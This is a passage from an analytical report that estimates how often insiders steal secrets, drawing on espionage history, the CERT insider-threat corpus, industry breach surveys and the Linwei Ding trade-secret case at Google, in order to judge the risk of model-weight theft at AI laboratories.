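The German evidence is harder to dismiss than the American. West Germany knew it was the Stasi's main target, had made working for the Stasi a crime, and had a counterintelligence service capable of large operations. Yet the HV A still had about 1,550 West German agents in 1989.

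### A multiplier for the observed rate

The estimates differ mainly in what they count as detection.

| Test of detection | Detected | All spies | Detection fraction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venona: prosecuted | 6 | 349 | 1.7% | 58 |
| Venona: government insiders prosecuted | 4 | about 118 | 3.4% | 30 |
| Soviet agents named by Bentley | 80 | 349–1,000 | 8–23% | 4–12 |
| HV A: a quarter of the dragnet's pace | 810 | 6,000 | 14% | 7 |
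| HV A: the dragnet's pace every year | 3,240 | 6,000 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Stasi agents active in 1989: later charged | 500 | 3,000 | 17% | 6 |

The two Venona prosecution figures are too extreme to apply to recent American data. The government could not use its best evidence because it was secret, and Philby's warning kept the FBI from catching people in the act. Since 1980 the Classified Information Procedures Act has given judges ways to handle secret evidence without publishing it, so a case like Hall's would be easier to bring today.

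For spies who succeed in passing information, a multiplier between 2 and 10 is defensible. A multiplier of 2 would mean that American investigators consistently do about as well as West Germany would have done with a permanent dragnet. A multiplier of 10 would mean that they find 10% of successful spies, which is a little below the lower German estimate and within the range for Bentley's names. A reasonable central value is 4, which means that investigators find a quarter of successful spies, as they would if inside sources and all other methods each had about a 13% chance of exposing a given spy. A value closer to 2 may be appropriate for agencies that actively look for spies among their own staff.

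The observed rates need a smaller correction than this because they also include people who failed. Of the 141 offenders on Herbig's list who started between 1980 and 2015, investigators intercepted 48 before they could pass anything. (Others may have tried and failed without anyone noticing, but they did no damage.) Only the number who succeeded, 93, needs to be multiplied to account for undetected spies. If investigators found a quarter of the successful spies, the total is 48 + 4 × 93, or 420, about three times the number known. Multiplying the successful spies by 2 or 10 instead would multiply the whole count by about 1.7 or 7.

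An observed rate that includes failed attempts should therefore be multiplied by about three, with a plausible range from just under two to seven. If offenders with a clearance failed about as often as the rest, the government-wide rate of 0.7 per million person-years becomes about 2 per million, with a range of 1.2 to 5. Using Venona's figure of 30 for government insiders would raise it to about 14 per million. That is a poor estimate for cleared staff today, but a useful stress test for a workforce with many people sympathetic to a foreign state and hardly any counterintelligence.

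## The CERT insider threat corpus

An engineer who takes a chip design to a competitor has more in common with someone who might copy model weights than most spies do. The best-known collection of such cases belongs to CERT, the cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) describes a database of more than 3,000 insider incidents, about fourteen times the number of offenders on Herbig's list. The database contains a lot of detail about how insiders steal, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

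### How cases enter the corpus

The work began in 2001 as a joint study with the US Secret Service. According to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), the Secret Service supplied the first 150 case files, which covered incidents in critical sectors such as banking between 1996 and 2002. Secret Service psychologists and CERT computer security specialists analysed the files together. A second joint study, in 2011, dealt with sabotage of computer systems.

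CERT's staff have since found further cases by searching court databases and the news. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) gives three conditions for including a malicious insider: the crime happened in the United States, a US court dealt with it (guilty pleas count), and there is enough information to understand what happened. For some cases the researchers also interviewed the offender. They code each case by what the insider did on the computer systems, how he behaved beforehand, and what pressures he was under, such as a demotion.

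The CERT Guide to Insider Threat's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* (2012) puts the corpus at more than 700 cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a set of course slides, gives over 1,600, but the guide published a year later gives only "over 1,500". The latest count is still the 3,000 from 2021. Insider Threat Analyst's *Annotated Bibliography*, an unofficial guide to the field, gives the same figure for a data standard the institute published in 2025.

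CERT has kept collecting cases and has widened its inclusion rules, so the corpus's growth is not evidence that insiders are committing more crimes. In 2012 every insider in the corpus had been found guilty in court. By 2021 CERT also accepted people who had lost a civil case. It has also added accidents and workplace violence.

### Fraud, sabotage, theft and misuse

CERT sorts malicious incidents by what the insider did. Fraud means changing an organization's data for personal gain, or stealing information that leads to a crime such as identity theft. A typical case is a clerk who sells driver's licences to people who aren't entitled to them. Sabotage means using computers to harm an organization or a person, and the usual saboteur is a system administrator who has lost his job or is about to lose it. Theft of intellectual property covers source code, designs, formulas and customer lists.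 Misuse of authorized access seems to include much of what CERT used to call "miscellaneous", such as reading a colleague's email or looking up a celebrity's records.

The table gives the shares for three years, leaving out espionage and accidents. The 2011 counts come from Trzeciak (2011), in *The Insider Threat*. Some incidents belong to more than one category, so the later columns add up to more than 100%.

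| Category | 2011 (520 cases) | 2017 (850 cases) | 2021 (1,314 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 48% | 49% | 55% |
| Theft of intellectual property | 16% | 29% | 20% |
| Sabotage | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Miscellaneous or misuse | 10% | 10% | 18% |

The 18% share for misuse in 2021 is an inference from Gardner and colleagues' diagram, which shows 1,079 incidents of fraud, theft and sabotage out of 1,314. The remaining 235 are presumably misuse. Their breakdown covers less than half of the 3,000 incidents.

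These shares depend partly on where CERT looked for cases. Between 2017 and 2021, the number of fraud incidents in the corpus rose from 417 to 728, while thefts of intellectual property rose from 250 to 268. Sabotage incidents fell from 173 to 169, which can happen in a cumulative count only if someone reclassifies or removes cases. Banks and insurers were the victims in 28% of the 1,515 incidents for which Gardner and colleagues give an industry, and information technology companies were the victims in 6.5%, or about 100 incidents.

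### Why the corpus gives no rate

A rate needs a population, and the corpus doesn't have one. Nobody knows how many people worked for the organizations that CERT would have heard from if something had gone wrong. The obvious substitute is the whole US workforce, which is about 150 million people in round numbers. The cases go back to 1996, so the 2021 corpus covers about 25 years:

3,000 ÷ (25 × 150 million) = 0.8 incidents per million person-years

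This figure is almost the same as the observed rate of espionage among people with a security clearance, 0.7 per million. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that American workers commit all insider offences combined, including fraud, theft and sabotage, about as often as cleared staff commit espionage. That can't be right, because payroll fraud alone is far more common than spying. The same calculation with the 1,600 incidents known in 2017 gives 0.5 per million. The calculated rate rose by more than half in four years because CERT added cases to its corpus.

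Restricting the calculation to theft of intellectual property does not improve it. The 268 thefts give a rate of 0.07 per million person-years if everyone in the workforce could have committed one. If only a million people had access to trade secrets worth stealing (an invented number), the rate is 11 per million. If, in addition, only a quarter of thefts reach a court or the police, it is 43 per million. The highest rate is 600 times the lowest, and the corpus gives no basis for choosing among the three.

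The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) warns that the CERT corpus leaves out insiders who were never detected, and that most of its incidents resulted in a prosecution or a lawsuit.

The corpus also leaves out most of the insiders whom employers caught. In a 2017 survey that CERT helped to run, organizations handled 76% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. When asked why they had not referred cybercrimes of any kind for legal action, organizations most often said that they could not identify the person responsible (44%), that the damage was too small (40%) and that they lacked evidence (32%). Only 7% mentioned bad publicity, though embarrassed companies may not admit to it in a survey. The corpus therefore over-represents thieves who did serious damage and left evidence. CERT puts the average impact of a theft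 of intellectual property at between $9 million and $30 million.

### The State of Cybercrime surveys

The US State of Cybercrime Survey, which CERT ran with the Secret Service and *CSO*, a magazine for security managers, looks more promising as a source of rates because it includes organizations that had no incident. The Software Engineering Institute's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017) describes a sample of about 400 organizations, with fewer than 100 to more than 10,000 employees, that reported on their previous year. The 2017 survey had 510 respondents.

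The table shows the share of organizations that reported an insider incident. The values up to 2016 come from the 2017 course slides, and *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) adds the 2017 value. There is no value for 2009.

| Year | Share | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 41% | 2012 | 53% |
| 2005 | 39% | 2013 | 39% |
| 2006 | 55% | 2014 | 42% |
| 2007 | 49% | 2015 | 43% |
| 2008 | 51% | 2016 | 34% |
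| 2010 | 43% | 2017 | 45% |
| 2011 | 53% | | |

These figures are shares of organizations, so they depend heavily on how many people each organization employs. If 34% of organizations had an incident in 2016 and each employed 100 people, the formula for the chance of at least one betrayal gives a rate of about 4,200 incidents per million person-years. If each employed 10,000 people, the rate was about 42 per million. An organization with fifty incidents also counts the same as an organization with one.

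A change in the mix of respondents can even produce a false trend. Suppose the true rate stays at 400 incidents per million person-years. A company with 100 employees then has a 4% chance of an incident in a year, and a company with 10,000 has a 98% chance. If half of the respondents are small and half are large, 51% of them will report an incident. If the next year's sample is 60% small, the share falls to 42%. The real series also fell nine percentage points from 2015 to 2016. In the 2017 edition, 59% of respondents had fewer than 500 employees, but without the same breakdown for other years, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from changes in company size.

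"Insider incident" is also a broad term here, and includes unintentional exposure of private information, which respondents blamed on insiders more often than on outsiders. Even the lower figure of 42 per million is 60 times the observed rate of espionage among cleared staff, but the two figures measure such different things that they can't be used to judge whether company employees are less trustworthy.

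### Who steals intellectual property, and for whom

The corpus shows what thefts tend to look like, but not how likely they are. The typical thief in CERT's 2017 profile is a current employee, often a scientist, engineer, programmer or salesperson, who has been with the organization for five years or more. About 85% of the thieves are men. Thieves mostly copy files at work, during normal hours, through access they already have.

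The 2017 slides list motives for 155 thefts, many of which had more than one. Competitive advantage for a business played a part in 69, financial gain in 67, helping a new employer in 51 and revenge in 15. In 37 thefts, or 24%, the insider wanted to benefit a foreign government or organization. That share is probably too high for theft in general, because federal prosecutors have more reason to pursue an engineer who sends designs abroad than an employee who takes a customer list to a local competitor.

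*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 thefts for a foreign beneficiary that did not involve classified or export-controlled information. More than 70% of the thieves were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for a domestic organization. In 22 of the 29 cases, the beneficiary was in the thief's country of birth. The foreign organization made the first contact in 6 cases and the insider in 11. The other 12 are unclear, so foreign recruitment could account for anything from a fifth to three fifths of the cases.

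In one of these cases, a foreign organization paid a senior research engineer more than $150,000 for trade secrets over more than five years. His employer found out only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for that organization. Many other spies have also been discovered through evidence from whoever received the secrets.

A rate that counts only people with permission to see the stolen material would miss some of the thieves in the same 29 cases. Collins and colleagues know what computer access the thief had in 21 of them. In 11, he had permission to see what he stole. In 6, he had an account but no permission for that material, and in 4 he had no authorized computer access at all. The thieves without any authorized access bribed colleagues, stole passwords or tricked people into helping. If thefts of model weights followed the same pattern, almost half would involve someone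 without permission to see the weights. The sample is small, though, and some of these companies may have had weaker controls than a laboratory would apply to its weights.

The evidence on accomplices is inconsistent. Trzeciak found that at least two insiders worked together in almost half of the 84 intellectual property thefts CERT had collected at the time. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders of all types, of whom only 11.5% colluded with another insider and 21.3% with an outsider. Intellectual property theft may involve more collusion than other offences, but Trzeciak also found insiders colluding in almost half of the frauds that involved altering data, so CERT may have changed how it chose or coded its cases.

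The difference has a modest effect on the risk to a laboratory. In the earlier example, a laboratory with 0.09 expected betrayals over five years had an 8.6% chance of at least one. If half of all thefts involved two insiders and half involved one, the same number of thieves would carry out a third fewer thefts, and the chance would drop to 5.8%. If only 11.5% of thieves worked in pairs, the chance would be 8.1%.

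### The last month before leaving

Moore and colleagues report that in 48 thefts of intellectual property, more than half of the insiders stole at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. According to their preliminary analysis, an organization could catch about 70% of such thieves by reviewing the last two months of each leaver's activity. Dark Reading's *10 best ways to stop insider attacks* quotes Dawn Cappelli of CERT as saying that most thieves act "within 30 days of resignation", which the magazine takes to mean before or after they leave. Moore and colleagues count back from the departure date. An employee who gives two weeks' notice may already have taken the files, so the organization needs logs from before the resignation.

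To estimate roughly how strong the clustering is, suppose that thieves stay with a company for five years and that half of all thefts happen in their last month. If the other half are spread evenly over the previous 59 months, a theft is 59 times as likely in the last month as in any earlier one.

Part of this effect probably comes from detection. A company has a reason to examine the laptop of an engineer who leaves for a competitor, but not that of one who copies files and stays. Suppose that companies are three times as likely to discover a theft in the last month. The true share of thefts in that month would then be a quarter instead of a half, and the risk in that month would still be about 20 times that in any other. *The prince of insiders* (2024), a separate analysis of 86 thefts of intellectual property, can't resolve this question because its cases also come from court documents.

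Catching a thief in his last month may also be too late. CERT puts the average theft of intellectual property at 15.3 months, so many of the thieves who took something just before leaving must have started much earlier. Moore and colleagues assume that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves, when he uses the material in a new job. That assumption fits an engineer who is starting a rival company, but not the one who sold secrets for five years while still employed.

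The clustering also means that a rate per person-year depends on how often people change jobs. Suppose two companies have the same number of engineers, but one loses 5% of them each year and the other loses 20%. Leavers at both are equally likely to steal, and half of the thefts at the first company happen around departures. The second company will have four times as many thefts by leavers and the same number of other thefts, so its overall rate will be 2.5 times as high. If only a quarter of thefts at the first company happen around departures, the ratio is 1.75. A rate measured in a workforce where people stay for decades would therefore be too low for one where people often leave for a competitor.

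## Industry breach reports

Three annual industry reports cover some of the insider cases that never reach a court, using confidential accounts from companies or the investigators who work for them. One report yields a rate per employee, which is hundreds of times the rate of espionage.

### What each report counts

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* is the only one of these reports devoted to insiders. The institute, a research firm, interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident. An incident is anything that diminishes an organization's "core data, networks or enterprise systems". The institute attributes 27% of incidents to malicious insiders, defined as people who use their access for harmful, unethical or illegal purposes. It attributes 53% to careless or negligent employees and 20% to outsiders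 who stole an employee's credentials.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers attacks of every kind. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police and insurers, supply anonymized case records, and Verizon adds its own investigations. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which disclosure of data to an unauthorized party is confirmed. The report includes more than 31,000 incidents from the year to October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were breaches.

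Insiders played a part in 12% of the breaches in Verizon's report, mostly by mistake. Verizon attributes 766 breaches (3.4%) to deliberate misuse of access and 1,750 (7.7%) to employee errors. It counts people who log in with stolen passwords as outsiders. It also counts former employees as outsiders, although the official US definition of an insider includes them.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is also based on research by the Ponemon Institute. The report's sample is 602 organizations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes 55% of the breaches to malicious attacks, 23% to human error and 22% to IT failure. The malicious attacks include those by hackers as well as insiders. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*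 (2025) shows malicious insiders separately, but only as a point on a chart, somewhere between 7% and 15% of breaches.

| Report | Percentages are shares of | Malicious insiders | Carelessness or error | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | Insider incidents | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| Verizon, 2026 | All breaches | 3.4% | 7.7% | 39%* |
| IBM, 2025 | All breaches | 7–15% | 26% | 7–15% |

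*Share of breaches involving neither error nor misuse in which someone abused credentials at any stage.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. If an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home, Verizon classes this as deliberate misuse. The Ponemon Institute classes people who don't follow rules on confidential data as negligent. Convenience was a motive in 60% of Verizon's misuse breaches, so if Verizon used that definition, the deliberate share of its insider breaches would fall from 30% to 12%. If the Ponemon Institute left out credential thieves, as Verizon does, its malicious share would rise from 27% to 34%.

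### A rate per employee

The Ponemon Institute reports the number of incidents at each organization, so its figures can be converted to a rate. It analysed 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations, and 27% of them, or about 2,020, were malicious, which is 5.7 per organization. The institute's own average is 6.3. The two figures differ slightly because the institute's averages for the three types of incident add up to 25.4 per organization, while 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations is 21.2. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* confirms that the averages are per year.

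malicious incidents per employee per year = 5.7 to 6.3 ÷ average headcount

The average headcount is the weak point because the result depends almost entirely on it, and the organizations range from fewer than 500 employees to more than 75,000.

| Average headcount | Malicious incidents per million employee-years |
|---|---|
| 500 | 11,400–12,600 |
| 5,000 | 1,140–1,260 |
| 15,000 | 380–420 |
| 30,000 | 190–210 |
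| 75,000 | 76–84 |

An average of 15,000 employees per organization is a reasonable guess. A few very large organizations can raise the average substantially. If one in ten had 100,000 employees, those alone would add 10,000 to it. But very large organizations probably don't dominate the sample, because the average organization spent $19.5 million a year on insider incidents, about midway between the $8.9 million for the smallest organizations and the $28.4 million for the largest. An average of 15,000 employees gives a rate of about 400 per million, and anything from 200 to 1,300 is plausible.

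The spending figures also suggest that this rate doesn't measure how often individuals misbehave. If malicious incidents are proportional to spending, organizations with fewer than 500 employees have about 2.9 a year and those with more than 75,000 have about 9.2. That is more than 5,700 per million employees in the small organizations and less than 125 per million in the large ones. It is hard to believe that employees of small organizations are over 45 times as likely to turn on their employer.

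The institute's sample selection could explain part of this difference. A company with 400 employees and a true rate of 400 malicious incidents per million employees a year would average 0.16 incidents a year, so in most years it would have none. A study that included only companies with at least one malicious incident would find an average of 1.08 at companies of this size, or 2,700 per million, nearly seven times the true rate. At a company with 15,000 employees, the same rule would make almost no difference. The institute includes companies with any kind of material insider incident, so the real distortion is smaller. Large companies may also notice a smaller share of their minor incidents.

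The institute concludes that insider incidents are becoming more frequent, because the share of organizations with at least 21 a year rose from 57% to 68%. Its totals don't show a longer-term rise. The 2018 study found 3,269 incidents at 156 organizations, an average of 21 each, which is the same as in the latest edition. Ponemon (2020), an article by the institute's founder, reported 4,716 incidents at 204 organizations, or 23 each. It also gave the frequency as 3.2 per organization, which may refer to only one type of incident. Using 3.2 as the total would give a rate about a seventh as high.

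### Why a share of breaches is not a rate

Verizon's 3.4% is the share of breaches that involved misuse. It can't be converted into a rate of malicious insiders among people with access, because it doesn't account for how many people had access and behaved well. The share can also change when insiders' behavior stays the same. If a collection of 10,000 breaches includes 700 by malicious insiders, their share is 7%, but adding 10,000 ransomware attacks from a new source lowers it to 3.5%.

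The misuse share in Verizon's reports fell from 8% in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk on extortion campaigns and ransomware groups. It attributes some of the decline to changes in who contributes and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

In an appendix to the report, risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against making the same mistake with its ransomware figure. Ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, but that doesn't mean an organization has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack, because the percentage applies only to attacks that succeeded, were noticed, and reached one of Verizon's contributors with enough detail to use.

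IBM's percentages are also a poor basis for a rate per employee because its sample includes only organizations that have had a breach. The sample would contain about 600 such organizations whether breaches were rare or common that year. If malicious insiders caused 7% to 15% of the breaches in the 2025 edition, that is 42 to 90 breaches. Dividing these by the number of employees at the 600 organizations would give a rate that depends on how many breached organizations the researchers recruited.

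Verizon's report includes one figure with a known population. Across almost 270,000 computers, NetClean, a company that looks for illicit material on work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising content on an employer's device. Verizon includes the figure because such people may be easier to blackmail. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 access holders would have about two of them. But this is a rate of vulnerability to coercion, and nobody has measured how many of these people go on to betray an employer.

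### Closing the gap with espionage

A rate of 400 per million is nearly 600 times the observed rate of espionage among Americans with a security clearance, 0.7 per million. The gap could be as small as about 100 times or as large as about 18,000 times with the most extreme headcounts in the table. Much of the gap disappears when the two rates count more similar things.

The omission of organizations without incidents is the easiest to correct. In the 2017 survey that CERT helped to run, 45% of organizations reported an insider incident. If the Ponemon Institute's sample represents only those 45%, and the rest had no incidents, the rate for all organizations is 180 per million rather than 400. The correction should probably be smaller, since organizations without incidents tend to be small and add few employees to the total.

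The rates also have different units. Herbig counts each spy once, however often he sold documents, while the Ponemon Institute counts incidents. Verizon's contributors report that a small group of employees commits many of the policy violations. If the average malicious insider causes two incidents, which is only a guess, the rate falls again, to 90 people per million.

The largest correction is for how serious the incidents are. Verizon found a financial motive in 33% of misuse breaches, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. Another 60% had a convenience motive, and the Ponemon Institute would probably call those negligence. Espionage makes up about one in ten of the rest. If the same is true of the institute's malicious incidents, the rate of espionage in companies is about 9 per million. Verizon's definition of espionage is broad and includes employees who take proprietary data to a competitor.

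These corrections reduce the gap from a factor of nearly 600 to about 13, but the last correction is uncertain. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages, and it knew what kind of employee was responsible in only 89 misuse breaches. If it knew the motive in equally few, the 4% represents about four cases, and a true share anywhere from 1% to 11% could have produced that result by chance. The rate of 9 could then be anywhere from 3 to 25, even if every other assumption were right.

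Some of the remaining gap probably reflects differences in disclosure. Company staff can describe an embarrassing incident to an interviewer who won't name them, but a spy appears on Herbig's list only after becoming publicly known. If governments dealt quietly with three quarters of the spies they found, as organizations in the 2017 survey did with insider incidents, the gap would shrink from a factor of 13 to about 3. Governments probably deal quietly with a smaller share than that, because they have more reason to prosecute a spy than a company has to prosecute a dishonest salesman. Vetting may account for some of the rest, since few company employees are vetted to the same standard as cleared personnel.

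Neither rate includes undetected insiders, and there is no good way to compare how many each one misses. In IBM's 2025 report, breaches by malicious insiders took an average of 194 days to identify, while the average successful spy lasts about five years. This difference may mean that companies find malicious insiders sooner, or that they find only the clumsy ones.

Nobody knows how much commercial interest changes the figures, so it can't be corrected for either. DTEX, which sells employee-monitoring software, sponsored the Ponemon Institute's study. DTEX's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) advertises that companies with an insider risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. The institute conducted the study independently, and there is no evidence that anyone inflated the count. But the study defines an insider incident broadly, which benefits a seller of monitoring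 software. DTEX also contributes data to Verizon, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

### Theft of the most valuable asset

A laboratory worried about its model weights has little use for a rate that includes stolen customer lists. The closest match is in Verizon's report, which says that insiders compromised data it calls "secrets", presumably including trade secrets, in 27% of the misuse breaches. If that percentage applied to all 766 misuse breaches, there would be about 200 such breaches, or 0.9% of the total. Verizon describes managers and other employees who take data to a new employer or use it to start a competing business, but it doesn't separate a company's most important design from an ordinary confidential file.

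IBM's data are less useful for this purpose. According to Security Management, thieves took intellectual property in 32% of breaches in the 2026 edition, and nearly 10% of breaches involved copying data to removable media. Either could be the work of an insider or an outsider. IBM also includes only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. Counting records suits customer data, but the theft of a chip design or a set of model weights would probably not qualify because it involves only a handful of files.

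The Ponemon Institute's cost figures don't give a reliable upper limit on the rate of intellectual property theft. They mostly measure what it costs to monitor, investigate and contain an incident, along with disruption and lost revenue, and a stolen design may be worth a fortune to a competitor but cost its owner very little to investigate. The institute's organizations each spent an average of $4.7 million a year on malicious incidents, and CERT's average impact for a theft of intellectual property is at least $9 million. If the whole $4.7 million went on thefts of that size, each organization would have about one every two years, or 35 a year per million employees if the average headcount is 15,000. Correcting for organizations without incidents would lower this to 16.

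A more basic difficulty is that all these rates divide by every employee, although most employees can't reach the most valuable asset. Suppose that 2% of a company's staff can copy it, and that they commit all the thefts. An annual rate of 9 thefts per million employees then becomes 450 per million people with access. For a laboratory with 1,000 access holders over five years, the first rate would mean a 4% chance of at least one theft and the second a 90% chance. None of the three reports gives the number of people with access, so they can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

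## Thefts from technology and AI companies

Court cases about thefts from AI and chip companies are rare, but they show what the thief could access, what he took, and how long the theft went unnoticed, details that industry reports leave out. The broadest count of such cases in the United States comes from a study of immigration.

### A national count of spies

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) lists 1,485 people identified as having spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Nowrasteh, who works for the Cato Institute, a think tank, compiled the list to study whether the threat of espionage justifies tighter limits on immigration. Firms were the victims of about 242 of these spies (16.3%), or eight a year. He leaves out hacking but counts anyone who secretly and unlawfully obtained a company's valuable information, so some of them may not have been insiders.

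Nowrasteh puts the annual chance of being an identified spy at 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people in the United States. These rates, 0.08 and 0.45 per million person-years, are both lower than the observed rate of 0.7 per million for people with a security clearance. They are poor guides to a research workforce, partly because the database includes many arms export offences. Violations of the Arms Export Control Act make up more than 65.7% of the offences against the government. If the same share applies to the people who committed them, about 810 of the 1,485 people in the database broke that law. Many of the 172 Mexican-born offenders had sold weapons, mainly to drug cartels and other criminal groups. Smuggling rifles requires no access to secrets, so these cases don't show how likely engineers are to steal secrets.

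A bigger problem, which also arises with the CERT corpus, is that the denominator includes people with no access to trade secrets worth stealing. Eight thefts a year from firms, divided by an average population of about 290 million, is 0.03 per million. If only 2 million people had such access (an invented number), the rate would be 4 per million, nearly 150 times as high.

The rate for foreign-born people also looks too low. The 890 foreign-born spies come to about 30 a year, which at a rate of 1 in 2.2 million implies a population of about 65 million. The census counted roughly 20 million foreign-born residents in 1990, and there were about 45 million in 2019. Nowrasteh may have included temporary visitors. With residents alone, the rate would be about 1 in 1.1 million, or eleven times the native-born rate instead of six.

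Neither gap can be applied to foreign-born and native-born colleagues in the same laboratory. Arms smuggling and embargo violations inflate both gaps, and neither accounts for immigrants being more likely than other Americans to work in engineering, where there is more to steal. A fair comparison would need the numbers of foreign-born and native-born people with the same access.

Nowrasteh suspects that investigators catch many commercial spies because engineers know what is valuable but are amateurs at stealing it. If so, investigators could be detecting a larger share of company thefts than the quarter estimated earlier for spies who succeed in passing information. But investigators would mostly catch amateurs even if skilled thieves were common, so the clumsiness of known thieves is weak evidence that most thieves are clumsy.

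### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer began in 2022 at Google, which had hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centers, including the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported.

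Prosecutors said that Google gave access to the trade secrets its former engineer took only to employees whose work related to them. His lawyers argued that much of the material was available to a large number of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Any rate based on the case depends on which account is right, because the number of people who could have committed the same theft might be a few hundred or many thousands.

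Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, although Google logged file transfers and had a system for spotting suspicious ones. He made the first upload on 21 May 2022. Less than a month later, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google.

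Estimates of how much he took have varied. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, and eleven months later prosecutors raised the figure to more than 1,000. Infobae reported 14,000 pages, 105 of them containing trade secrets. The 105 are probably documents rather than pages, since Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) says jurors worked through more than 100 documents, and prosecutors counted over 2,000 pages of secrets. The secrets covered Google's AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. None of the charges concerned model weights.

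Google did not discover the main theft for 19 months and nearly missed it altogether. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

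About three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

The evidence needed to catch Ding had been in Google's logs since the first day, but nobody had a reason to look until the company learned of his appearance at the conference. Defectors and foreign sources similarly exposed many of the spies discussed earlier, but a company can't count on having such a source. If Ding had stayed away from the conference and uploaded nothing in December, he might have left as an ordinary employee changing jobs.

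The case also shows a limit of reviewing people's activity shortly before they leave, which is when CERT finds that thefts cluster. A review of Ding's last two months would have found the December upload but missed the main theft, which he had finished eight months before his last day.

It is less clear how far his success applies to model weights. The weights of a leading model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, too much to paste into a notes application. A company that watches for large transfers should therefore have a better chance of catching someone who copies weights than someone who copies design documents.

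### The verdict and the sentence

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* cites his application to a Chinese government talent program, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. His lawyers told the jury that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

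In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge's order, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, refers to Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. The talent program application dates from late 2023, after that period.

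On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

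Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts against Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. A list of people convicted of economic espionage would have included him in July 2026 but not in September, and may include him again, even though his conduct hasn't changed. Theft of trade secrets is the better category for a laboratory to count, because the laboratory has lost control of a stolen design whether or not a court can prove who was meant to benefit.

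At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen, but in the August order he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The second description is more worrying for a laboratory, because someone stealing that way went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with extensive logging.

### Other AI and chip companies

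Several other thefts have reached the courts, but how firmly the facts are established varies a lot.

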